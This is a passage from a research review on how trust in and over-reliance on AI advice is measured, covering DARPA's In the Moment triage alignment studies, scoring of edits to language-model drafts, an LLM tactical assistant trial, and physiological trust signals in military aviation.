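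The students' decisions stayed the same, but their over-reliance rate depended on who marked them:

| Standard | Images | Decisions that accepted wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Library labels | 50 | 15.6% |
| Panel, leaving out indeterminate images | 27 | 7.8% |
| Panel, counting indeterminate as healthy | 50 | about 14% |
| Panel, counting indeterminate as arthritic | 50 | about 21% |

A little over half of the fall from 15.6% to 7.8% came from leaving out the hard images, and the rest came from new labels on the others. The AI's apparent benefit depended just as much on the expert standard. By the library labels, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, but most of that gain was on the images that the panel could not place. Baltay and colleagues claim only that conclusions about behaviour changed with the expert standard, not that the panel was closer to the truth. They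 also report that, after discussion, the panel sometimes gave different grades to images with identical independent ratings, which is a good reason to publish the ratings from before the discussion.

A panel's approval shows that qualified people who did not know the source of a piece of advice thought it sound, but they may still have been wrong. Officers from the same staff college, for example, may agree because they learned the same doctrine. If three colonels split two to one over a course of action, a captain who sided with the one has not clearly made an error. Panels may agree more readily on whether a plan could work, which is roughly what the viability scores in US Air Force planning trials measure. But agreement that a plan could work does not show that a captain was wrong to reject it for another workable plan.

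### The spread of expert answers

Researchers can also use the disagreement as the standard. DARPA took this idea from medical imaging, where radiologists draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places. Engineers compare an algorithm's line with the radiologists' lines, and if it stays within their spread over many trials, they call the algorithm's performance comparable to a human's.

In *An Approach for Visualizing Comparison of Human and AI Decision-Making*, Phillips, Tanaka and Woods made an early attempt to compare human and AI decisions in battlefield triage, the job of deciding whom to treat first. In one scenario, a bomb hits two vehicles carrying an intelligence officer whose return to base is critical to the mission. He has an eye injury. One soldier has burns over 90% of his body, and another has lost part of a leg and is deteriorating fast. The team scored each respondent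 on five attributes, such as how much they put the mission first and how willing they were to withhold care. A respondent who puts the mission first might treat the officer early. The paper demonstrates a method but can't support conclusions about medics, because only ten people took part, five of them without medical training, and the published figures are synthetic approximations of their answers.

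When an officer accepts an AI's plan that falls within this range, the test shows only that a competent colleague might have done the same. The plan may still be bad, because experts can share a blind spot, and a plan better than any of theirs would fall outside the range. The test also gets weaker as disagreement grows. If half the experts would send the convoy north and half south, either choice passes. The range may also change, since even experts may not converge on consistent preferences, according to *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), which studied triage decisions.

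### What the officer knew and what she did

Under the strategy-graded standard that Fok and Weld prefer, accepting the northern route is right even when the convoy is lost, because the AI's advice was expected to do better. But they list several possible grounds for that expectation. One is the AI's past record. Another is the details of the case, as when a photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow. A third is the direction of the advice, since an AI that rarely gives false alarms deserves more belief when it raises an alarm. Two evaluators could therefore judge the same acceptance differently because they disagree about what the officer should have known.

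To apply this standard, researchers should save what was on the officer's screen and hide the outcome from reviewers, so that luck doesn't affect the score. Reviewers still have to estimate the probabilities, and for a plan that an army will use only once, a figure like 80% is a matter of opinion. Even if they agree on the probabilities, they also have to judge how much danger to the village is acceptable for a faster convoy.

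Process standards do not require probabilities. An evaluator asks whether the officer checked where the AI's information came from, looked for evidence against the plan and stated the assumptions behind it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) distinguishes *first-order* decisions, such as which path to take at a fork, from *second-order* decisions about how to choose, such as by following a rule, taking small steps or delegating to someone else. An evaluator using a process standard grades the second-order decision, so the standard works for plans that nobody carried out and for questions on which experts disagree.

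The checklist measures diligence, and a careful officer can still choose badly. An experienced officer may recognise a sound plan in seconds and fail the checklist. If the convoy has to move in ten minutes, checking everything could be a worse mistake than skipping some checks. Officers can also tick boxes without doing the work, as Wong and Gerras heard about mandatory training, so a log showing that an officer opened the intelligence report is better evidence than her word that she read it.

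### DARPA's In the Moment programme

Researchers in DARPA's In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, measure how closely an AI's priorities match a particular person's, then test whether a closer match makes that person more willing to hand decisions to it. This avoids having to decide which expert is right. The programme's manager, Turek (2024), defines trust in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* as the willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. This definition is narrower than the attitude Lee and See describe, and closer to reliance.

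According to DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work* (2023), Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology set out to identify the attributes that lead people to decide differently. Other parts of the programme cover the alignment score, the evaluation, and law and ethics. The first phase dealt with triage by small military units.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, explain how the scoring works. A medic first answers a series of short triage problems, each designed to bring out one attribute. For example, a problem may set several moderately injured patients against one severely injured patient, to show how far the medic tries to save as many lives as possible. The researchers turn the answers into a probability distribution, which shows both the medic's usual leaning and how much it varies. They do the same for the AI and measure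 the gap between the two distributions with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. As a simplified example, suppose a medic favours the larger group in 80% of problems. An AI that does so in 60% has a divergence of 0.03 from her, and one that does so in 20% has a divergence of 0.28. Finally, the medic sees a set of decisions, without being told whether a human or an AI made them, and rates how much she trusts the decision-maker.

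The early results were mixed. In a trial with 32 medics, physicians, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust. Participants answered only about 12 problems per attribute, although the team thought an accurate profile needed 30 to 50. In the next study, the team added injury-severity scores and showed participants the options the decision-maker rejected. Alignment then predicted trust for saving the most lives, but not for concern with patients' later quality of life. It predicted trust for both attributes only after the team rescored the answers by a new method. The new method may well be better, but the team devised it after a disappointing result and applied it to the same data, so the finding needed to be tested on new data.

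McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report such a test on military personnel. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured four attributes:

- *Merit focus* is how far a person gives priority according to patients' moral responsibility for the situation.
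- *Affiliation focus* is how far they favour patients connected to their own unit.
- *Personal safety* is how far they protect themselves when treating patients in danger.
- *Search or stay* is whether they look for more casualties or keep treating the ones they have.

Participants then rated their trust in AI decision-makers that ranged from closely aligned with them to misaligned, including a baseline AI that the team had not adjusted to them. Trust rose with alignment. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI's settings covered one attribute and 0.23 when they covered several. When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. That matches the programme's second-phase target, which was to raise this preference from 60% to 85%, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, which built AI decision-makers for the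 programme.

The two results are compatible, because a forced choice records which AI a medic prefers but not by how much. The correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings, but even a small difference in trust can decide a forced choice. A medic who would rate one AI at 3.6 out of 5 and the other at 3.5 still has to pick one, and cannot answer "neither". The 85% therefore does not show that medics would hand a real casualty to either AI.

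McVay and colleagues also found that the attribute scores predicted behaviour in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which people treated casualties and whom they evacuated. This suggests that the scores reflect more than how people answer written questions. British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025, in which an AI played a "lead medic" who was either aligned with them or not. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes the trials but gives no results.

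### Trust, or a preference for agreement?

There is a good case for measuring trust this way. When two competent medics disagree because they value different things, each can reasonably want a deputy who shares their priorities. The researchers measured those priorities separately from trust, and in the blinded studies participants could not raise their ratings just to please an institution that wants AI to succeed. The method does not require a known right answer, and the alignment scores predicted both choices and ratings.

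But the same results would appear if people simply liked an AI that agreed with them. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot for the programme with 263 civilians who had no medical or triage training. The researchers counted a decision-maker as aligned if it made the same choice as the participant in a similar scenario. Alignment correlated with trust at 0.22 in one sample and 0.15 in the other, which is similar to the result among the medics, though the measures differ and the comparison is rough. Agreement was thus associated with trust even among people with no triage training. Liu and Moore (2025) describe the danger as asymmetric acceptance, in which people find an AI trustworthy when it matches their beliefs and dismiss it as biased when it does not.

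A medic and an AI can also agree on bad practice. *ALIGN* (2025), which describes software for steering a language model's decisions, has a scenario in which a thief is more badly injured than the person who tried to stop him. An unadjusted model treats the thief first, while a model set to value moral desert treats the other person first, citing greater "moral merit". In war, the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A medic who strongly values merit could trust the second model completely and could break the law by following it.

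*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate weighs an agent's alignment against its accuracy and the actions open to it. Delegating every kind of problem requires near-perfect alignment and complete confidence in the agent's beliefs, but delegating one kind can be best even when the agent's values differ significantly from the person's. In a simplified triage experiment for an Arizona State University thesis, Lee found that participants never delegated to a collaborator whose goals differed from theirs. If medics did the same with an AI that was far better than they were at detecting internal bleeding, they could be under-relying on it.

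The evidence so far supports a modest link between alignment and willingness to delegate, but does not establish whether the delegation is appropriate. Turek presented the alignment score in 2024 as a method for establishing "appropriate trust". The current programme page, DARPA's *In the Moment*, describes the narrower question of whether alignment affects willingness to delegate.

Planted errors could help to answer the broader question. Researchers could show medics four AIs, two aligned with them and two not, and have one of each pair make clear clinical mistakes, such as leaving a severe bleed untreated. If medics abandoned both faulty AIs equally readily, alignment would not be keeping them from noticing incompetence. If they forgave the aligned one more often, alignment would itself be a cause of over-reliance. The answer matters more now than it did in the first phase. Kitware reports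 that the second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends to cybersecurity, aims at delegation with no human in the loop to catch mistakes.

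## Measuring reliance on plans and reports drafted by language models

Agreement and switching rates work as measures of reliance when the advice is a single answer, such as "hostile aircraft". They do not suit a ten-page draft from a language model, because an officer may keep some paragraphs, correct others and ask the model to redo the rest.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a user can rely on one claim in a text and doubt another. They also ask what a researcher should record when someone accepts a model's argument for an option but chooses a different one. Claims also differ in importance, since a wrong fuel figure can stop a brigade but a wrong paragraph number probably won't.

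Users also shape the model's advice through their prompts. If an officer tells the model to send the convoy north and then accepts its plan for the northern route, she is partly accepting her own instruction. The Modern War Institute describes a brigade staff whose AI tool drafted an order from a transcript of the officers' planning discussion, which meant that much of the content was already theirs.

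Researchers have tried several other measures, mostly in civilian work such as medicine.

### How much of the wording survives

The easiest method is to have a computer compare the draft with the final version. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of words you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that edit distance is a common measure in research on AI-drafted replies to patients.

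Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, turned edit distance into a reliance score:

reliance = 1 − (edit distance ÷ number of words in the longer text)

A score of 1 means the user changed nothing. The team left out common words such as "the" but kept "not", since deleting it reverses a sentence's meaning.

In this civilian study, 26 NASA researchers edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words each on papers about Mars exploration. For one text they had ordinary source citations, and for the other they had an interface that flagged unsupported claims and findings the model had left out. Their trust in the model averaged 4.22 out of 7 with the citations and 3.68 with the flags, but their reliance scores, based on edit distance, were almost the same (0.73 and 0.75). Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people trusted the model less with the flags but relied on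 it just as much. That may be right, but the flags could also have led people to make better edits of the same total length, which edit distance would not detect.

Edit distance counts changed words, regardless of meaning. Correcting one fuel figure in a 1,000-word annex lowers the score from 1 to 0.999. Moving a 200-word paragraph from the beginning to the end lowers it to about 0.6, although the content is the same. Military orders also follow a fixed format, so a draft will share some wording with an order that an officer wrote without seeing the draft.

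Different overlap scores can give very different results for the same text. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 replies by doctors at a Dutch hospital, using two standard measures of shared words, ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1. Doctors chose to start from the AI's draft in 58% of replies. In 302 of these, which the team chose for their low BLEU-1 scores, the median was 0.01 on BLEU-1 but 0.58 on ROUGE-1. Depending on the measure, an evaluator could report that doctors had kept almost nothing or more than half. Doctors used the draft in only 25% of replies if use is defined as a BLEU-1 score of at least 0.1.

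A low editing rate is also ambiguous. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 doctors in California who used AI to draft notes from conversations with patients. The doctors changed 9% of the words in the median note and left 15% of notes untouched. Individual doctors' average editing rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The doctor at 1.9% may have had excellent drafts or may not have been reading them, and the team did not link edits to errors in a way that would show which.

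People may also reword a draft because someone rewards them for it. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two civilian experiments in which some writers were paid for originality and others for quality. Those paid for originality copied less of the AI's text word for word, but they kept using the AI. A staff whose commander dislikes machine-sounding prose might likewise reword an AI draft without changing any of its facts.

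### Scoring an annex claim by claim

A better method is to score what happens to each claim. Suppose a language model drafts a logistics annex, the part of an order that covers supplies and transport. The annex contains 40 checkable claims, and researchers have planted errors in four of them. Officer E rewrites 48% of the wording, mostly for style, and leaves all four errors, while Officer F rewrites 8% and corrects all four.

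| | Officer E | Officer F |
|---|---|---|
| Draft wording kept | 52% | 92% |
| Planted errors corrected | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Correct claims left correct | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Correct claims in the final annex | 36 of 40 (90%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |

Comparing the claims shows that E relied too much on the model, accepting everything it got wrong, whereas text overlap suggests that F did. E's annex is still 90% correct because most of the draft was right, so researchers should report the share of errors corrected separately from overall accuracy. They should also count the correct claims that an officer changes to incorrect ones, because otherwise an officer who changes every number could appear vigilant.

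To score an annex this way, researchers list its claims before the trial. Two markers who do not know which officer wrote which version then record whether each claim is unchanged, corrected, changed but still wrong, or deleted. Deletions need a separate rule, because deleting a wrong delivery time removes the error but leaves the drivers without a time. Claims can also depend on each other. If one wrong fuel consumption rate produces five wrong totals, counting six errors would exaggerate the mistake.

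Four errors are too few to judge one officer by. The 95% confidence interval for F's correction rate runs from about 40% to 100%, and the true uncertainty may be greater, because an officer who skims a page will tend to miss all the errors on it.

Civilian studies have used parts of this method. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edits to AI-drafted notes by what each edit changed. About 40% concerned tests, procedures or lab orders, and only 7% concerned tone or degree of certainty. Agreement among the eight coders was moderate (a kappa of 0.57). Because the study classified only edits, it could not measure how many wrong claims clinicians left unchanged.

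*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), a newsroom study, examined errors in finished news videos. An editor traced 11 of 15 major errors to the AI tool, and the people making the videos had accepted all 11. The study does not report how many AI errors they caught, so their correction rate is unknown.

Researchers also need to know which claims an editor could have checked, because missing an error that nobody could check is not automation bias. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) examined how people edited AI-drafted video descriptions for blind audiences. Most editors left some subtle errors in place, such as a draft that said a circle was drawn around the wrong part of a neuron. Another draft mentioned chili sauce, a detail from the video's online description, which editors could not see on the editing screen.

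### Weighting errors by consequence

Suppose one of the four planted errors understates the brigade's fuel requirement, and the other three are small mistakes in delivery times. Officer G corrects the three delivery times but misses the fuel error. Officer H corrects only the fuel error. G has corrected 75% of the errors and H 25%, but most commanders would prefer H's annex.

Weights can reflect this. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models analyse a military mission, gives a point a weight of 9 if missing it breaks the analysis, 5 if missing it materially weakens the analysis and 2 if it is useful nuance. If the fuel error has a weight of 9 and each of the three wrong times has a weight of 2, the total is 15.

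| | Officer G | Officer H |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, unweighted | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Weighted, fuel error = 9 | 6 of 15 (40%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Weighted, fuel error = 5 | 6 of 11 (55%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |

H scores higher only if the fuel error is given a weight above 6, so logistics officers should set the weights before anyone sees the results, as MA-Bench did.

Adding up weighted errors can also hide a serious one. In the California study, doctors rated errors from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm). Each note began with four points, one each for inclusions, omissions, inventions and bias, and lost 0.2 points for each step of severity. A note with one error of severity 5 scored 3 out of 4, the same as a note with three errors of severity 2, 2 and 1. An army could avoid this by reporting the most serious errors separately, so that good formatting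 in a plan's annex cannot offset an error that leaves a brigade without fuel.

### What the draft leaves out

Suppose the model's annex leaves out a plan for evacuating casualties. F's perfect score would not change, because the omission is not one of the 40 claims.

Models may leave things out more often than they get them wrong. In MA-Bench, a model receives ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and writes a mission analysis brief, which states the tasks, limits and risks before anyone proposes a plan. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements for ten such crises, and the best of twenty models met 62% of them. In a rough classification by keyword, 60% of the failures on these requirements were plain omissions and under 2% were wrong or unsupported statements. Outright errors were not rare, however, because each brief also contained about four of the specific mistakes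 that the experts had listed.

MA-Bench grades models, not the people who use them, but researchers could adapt it. They would mark the model's draft against the list of requirements, then mark the officer's final version the same way. If the draft meets 62 of 100 requirements and the final version meets 70, the officer has fixed 8 of the 38 gaps. The marking is uncertain, since four trained planners agreed only moderately on whether briefs met the requirements (kappa of 0.42).

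Someone has to list what the plan or report should contain without using the model's draft. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal drafting, argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. Checking the draft with other AI systems does not remove the difficulty. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI checkers on them. The best system found 71. Together they found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

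People also leave things out, so an omission in the final text does not always come from the AI. In Song, Park and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six of 50 AI drafts omitted something, but doctors writing the same notes by hand omitted the same item in 21 of 36 cases. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* also found a significant omission in a clinician's summary. MA-Bench has no human-written briefs for comparison because a planning team needs a week or more to write one.

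### Prompts, source checks and reading time

Researchers can use logs to trace how an officer arrived at her final text. In a story-writing experiment, Jo and Raghavan saved every request to the AI and a copy of the writer's text every five seconds. Participants sent an average of 3.6 requests, and 91% asked for at least one complete draft. With such a record, a researcher can see whether an idea came from the user or the model, and whether the user accepted a paragraph at once or reworked it.

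Records of source checks help show whether an officer verified claims before accepting them. Officer F might have checked the 36 correct claims she kept, or she might have accepted them without checking. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that heavy use with little checking may signal over-reliance even when the usual measures look good.

A log records only what happens on the screen. An officer may check a fuel figure by telephoning the depot, which the log won't record. Another may open the stock report without reading it. A third may ask the same model whether its figure is right, which looks like a check but gives her no independent evidence. In the NASA study, people clicked on source information an average of 12.5 times with the flags and 8.3 times with the citations, but the difference could be due to chance.

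Time is just as hard to interpret. Doctors in the Dutch study took a median of 53 seconds to begin a reply when they kept much of the draft, compared with 34 seconds when they started from a blank page. They then wrote faster with the draft, so the total time was about the same (153 seconds with the draft and 157 from a blank page). They probably spent the extra 19 seconds reading the draft, but a pause to answer a colleague's question would have looked the same in the log.

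A very short approval time can show that an officer did not read a whole document. Small Wars Journal describes a staff exercise in which intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages with AI, after rarely exceeding three pages in earlier years. At 500 words a page and 250 words a minute, 20 pages take 40 minutes to read, so an officer who approves such a summary after five minutes has not read it all. Approval after an hour does not show that the officer read it, because the officer may have spent most of that time on other work.

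### Blind comparison with work done without AI

Researchers can also ask whether the officer's final text is better than what she would have written alone. Song and colleagues had six emergency doctors in Seoul write discharge notes for 50 cases by hand and, after an hour's break, edit AI drafts for the same cases. Three other doctors rated the handwritten notes, the raw drafts and the edited drafts without knowing which was which.

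| Average rating out of 5 | By hand | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |

The AI's help improved the notes, but the doctors' edits made its drafts slightly less complete and correct. That looks like mild under-reliance, with doctors removing material they should have kept. The evidence is thin, however. The raters agreed poorly on correctness, and they saw each unedited draft six times. When the team counted only the first set of ratings, the unedited drafts were no longer significantly better. The doctors had also worked through every case by hand before they saw a draft, which may have made them more willing to change it.

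A blind comparison measures the quality of the product, which is what a commander cares about most. But an excellent draft that nobody read would still get high marks, so researchers also need the claim-level score to assess how the product came about.

A military trial shows how much the marking scheme matters. In Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), 14 students at the US Army Command and General Staff College prepared a mission analysis largely by hand, while two students produced one with AI agents. The article rates the AI brief at 60% "equivalence" to the human one, or 90% without the slides that needed maps and diagrams, where 100% means an exact match with the human staff's work. The article describes the AI's mission statement as clearer than the students' version, but on a strict reading of the scale this improvement would lower the AI's score. The article does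 not mention blind marking.

### An AI assistant in a simulated site defence

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) tested how people use a language model's suggestions as a situation develops. The team, from Dstl and the defence company CAE, connected the assistant to GESI, a CAE simulation in which users direct military units on a map.

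The participants were ten CAE employees with no military experience. Each had to protect a sensitive site with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. They sent units to investigate and then resolve threats, such as an intruder or a lost civilian. Everyone did four trials, two with the assistant and two without. In each pair, one trial had five threats in sequence and the other had 14, some at the same time.

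One language model wrote an overall plan that the participants never saw. A second used that plan to suggest the next step whenever the situation changed, and a third answered questions. The researchers recorded participants' conversations with the assistant, where they looked, how many threats they dealt with and how fast. After each trial, participants rated their workload and the system's usability, and after trials with the assistant they also rated their trust in it.

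In each trial, people asked the assistant only about one question of their own and answered yes or no to about four of its offers of more detail. They spent about 20% of the time looking at its window, and watched the simulation less. When there were 14 threats, they investigated 67% with the assistant and 84% without it, but resolved about the same share either way (41% and 42%). The assistant was at best no help in this task, and seems to have distracted people when they were busiest.

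Average trust was 70 points with five threats and 52.5 with 14. People did not look at or question the assistant significantly less in the busier trial, although ten participants are too few to rule out a moderate change.

Most suggestions seemed credible to the researchers, but they did not formally measure accuracy. Some answers were plainly wrong. For example, one user received a reply that more armed units were available when there was only one. The assistant could also reveal future threats because the first model had access to the scenario files. A participant could therefore have done well by asking what would happen next.

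Price and colleagues note that the task may have been too simple to need an AI, that the participants were new to everything, and that the text-heavy window was poorly designed. Trained officers with a better interface might get different results.

The study did not measure whether people followed the suggestions, which is its most important gap for research on reliance. Participants could follow a suggestion without typing anything, so the low number of questions does not show low reliance. The team saved logs from the assistant and the simulation, and could match each suggestion with the next unit that the participant sent. The trials without the assistant would provide a baseline, since most people would send a guard to a lost civilian anyway. If 80% of moves matched the suggestions in trials with the assistant, and 70% of moves in trials without it matched what it would have suggested,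 the assistant would have changed about one move in ten.

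## Eye tracking, brain activity and other physiological signals

In the simulated site defence, people spent about a fifth of their time looking at the AI assistant's window. They may have been relying on the assistant, checking its claims or struggling to read its output. All physiological measures of trust have this problem, because a sensor records only a gaze, a pulse or a voltage, and the researcher must infer the attitude behind it.

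Researchers have tried to infer trust from six main signals:

| Signal | What the sensor records | Suggested link to trust | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Where people look, how often and for how long | People check a machine less when they trust it | Screen layout, workload, scanning habits |
| Pupil size | The diameter of the pupil | Pupils widen with mental effort, including the effort of checking | Brightness, workload, fear |
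| Heart rate variability | Variation in the time between heartbeats | It tends to fall under stress, which distrust may cause | Exertion, breathing, fatigue, fear |
| Skin conductance | How easily a small current crosses the skin, which rises with sweat | It rises when a machine does something alarming | Heat, movement, any startling event |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltages on the scalp from brain activity | The brain reacts to errors, including a machine's | Surprise, blinking, muscle movement |
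| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface, measured with light | Deciding whether to rely on a machine takes mental effort | Any other mental effort, blood flow in the scalp |

### Trust or arousal?

Most of these signals reflect *arousal*, the body's general state of alertness. If a fighter pilot's heart races just after an AI misidentifies a radar contact, she may have lost confidence in the AI, but she may also be startled, busy correcting the mistake, or afraid of the missile it misidentified.

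Machine learning does not remove this ambiguity. Researchers usually train a *classifier*, a program that sorts recordings into categories, on examples labelled "high trust" or "low trust". What it learns depends on where those labels come from. If the labels mark whether the automation was working or failing, the classifier may learn to detect surprise, because failures are usually unexpected. If they are the operator's own ratings, it learns to predict those ratings, including any inflated to please a superior officer. If they record whether the operator accepted or rejected the automation's advice, it predicts something that a log already records, although a few seconds' warning of a rejection could be useful.

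An experiment could separate surprise from distrust. Researchers would tell a pilot that the aid is about to misread the next three contacts, so that she distrusts it but its errors do not surprise her. At another point they would startle her with something unrelated to the aid, such as a radio failure. A classifier that detects distrust should respond only in the first situation.

The US Army's aeromedical researchers have been sceptical of these signals. *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten years of research on measuring trust through questionnaires, behaviour and physiology. Scientists rated the quality of the studies, and military pilots rated how well each measure would suit military flying. The team recommended 28 measures, cautiously recommended 23 and did not recommend six. Several physiological measures were suitable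 for flight, but Ranes and colleagues explain in their report on 17 Army aviators that all of these track arousal, which is a better sign of stress than of trust. They therefore left physiology out of that study, which found a gap between the aviators' trust ratings and their use of the automation.

### Gaze as a record of checking

The aeromedical objection is strong for pulse and sweat but weaker for gaze, because looking at an instrument is one way of checking a machine. Researchers who study automation bias need to know whether a pilot looked at the gauge that contradicted the AI. An eye tracker can show this, although a glance does not prove that the pilot took in the reading. Unlike questionnaires, sensors also record continuously without interrupting anyone.

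In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues used gaze in this way with 24 Army aviators, counting time spent looking at automated jobs as a sign of low trust. Each aviator did four ten-minute sessions on an updated version of the four-job simulation that the 17 aviators had used. In two sessions, the system suggested when to hand a job to the automation, and the aviator decided. In the other two, the system automated jobs and returned them to the aviator without the aviator's approval. The team also varied how much the display explained about the system's decisions. They measured workload from heart activity and pupil size, and took separate resting measurements for the two displays because brightness affects the pupil.

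Taken together, the trust measures differed clearly between voluntary and forced handoffs (p = .002), mainly because aviators watched automated jobs more when the handoffs were forced. When the measures were tested separately, the time spent watching automated fuel management was the only one that differed significantly (p = .049), and scores on the TOAST questionnaire did not.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs improved trust. But if a system may return a job at any moment, a sensible pilot will monitor that job to be ready to resume it, however much she trusts the automation. The automation was also designed to perform at only about 80%, so some of the monitoring was probably appropriate.

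### The Continuous Online Numerical Score

To interpret a signal, researchers need to know what the operator was thinking at the time. The Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS) is a single trust rating from 1 to 5 that people update during a mission.

*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) reports a test with 28 people, 11 of whom had served in the military. Participants directed simulated drones to find tornado survivors and deliver supplies in four 12-minute missions. The system suggested flight paths, alternating every three minutes between good paths and poor ones, which might take a drone through thick smoke. Thirty seconds after each rating, participants were prompted for another and pressed one key to raise, keep or lower their score.

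Participants were more likely to accept suggestions without reading them when they rated their trust higher. The evidence for this is limited, because they read 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions and accepted only 23 sets unread. The statistical test treated hundreds of responses from the same 28 people as independent, which makes the link look more certain than it is. Collecting the ratings also interrupted participants, because they often ignored the prompt until a researcher reminded them aloud.

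Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, moved CONS to an F-16 simulator. Their 14 military pilots and 14 novices used a tablet in the cockpit to control four uncrewed aircraft hunting enemy air defences. Each mission had five radar contacts, some decoys. The system gave each contact a confidence score, and participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. The researchers made some scores accurate and others misleading. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

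Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions that the researchers classed as having good recommendations and 2.37 in the two they classed as bad. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which scores were accurate in two of the four missions, so it is hard to say how large a change in accuracy produced this difference. CONS correlated at 0.59 with a trust questionnaire that participants completed after each mission. The questionnaire correlated at 0.48 with how often people followed recommendations, but CONS had no significant relationship with how often they did so. This is disappointing because CONS is meant to capture trust as people make decisions, though the analysis used mission averages and so did not test individual moments.

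The physiological results were weaker. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands, and more data were lost to experimenters' mistakes, so only the pilots' heart data were usable. Scielzo and Lin compared heart rates within 30 seconds of each "trust event" (a report telling the pilot whether a decision had been right) with heart rates at other times. Heart rate was slightly lower around these reports, by about 0.07 standard deviations (p < .01).

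Scielzo and Lin call this a preliminary relationship between heart rate and trust, but they did not compare moments of high and low trust. Half of each window also came before the report, when the pilot could not have been reacting to it. The difference could reflect anticipation, relief or whatever the pilot was doing with the aircraft.

### Trust measurement in Air Combat Evolution

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme extended trust measurement to real aircraft. SoarTech led the first phase of the trust research, with Collins Aerospace, the University of Iowa and Raytheon, according to *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust* in the trade publication Halldale. Javorsek's Air Force briefing *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022) outlines a method in which the pilot works on a mission-command task during a semi-automated dogfight, while a tracker in the helmet records where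 the pilot looks. A pilot who trusts the automation should be able to give more attention to the mission.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) tested a very similar method in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*. The team came from Iowa and Collins Aerospace, so the study is probably part of the same effort. In nine live-flight scenarios, nine pilots managed a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers proposed measuring trust by whether pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they looked over to check on it, and their mental workload. They checked these indicators against questionnaires, but left it to later work to establish whether this trust was appropriate.

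The programme partly funded *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026). Pilots in the study did other combat tasks during live manoeuvres, while the agents' control was only simulated. When the researchers added a system to guide the pilots' attention, trust and task performance rose and workload fell. This shows how workload can confound measures of trust. Any signal that falls with workload would have seemed to track trust in this experiment, even if the two were unrelated.

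Pilots' opinions of an agent may also depend on the opponent. In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (2024), six students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School rated how appropriately an agent behaved in dogfights where a human pilot carried out its directions. Their ratings varied with the difficulty of the opponent. A drop in trust during a flight may therefore mean that the fight got harder.

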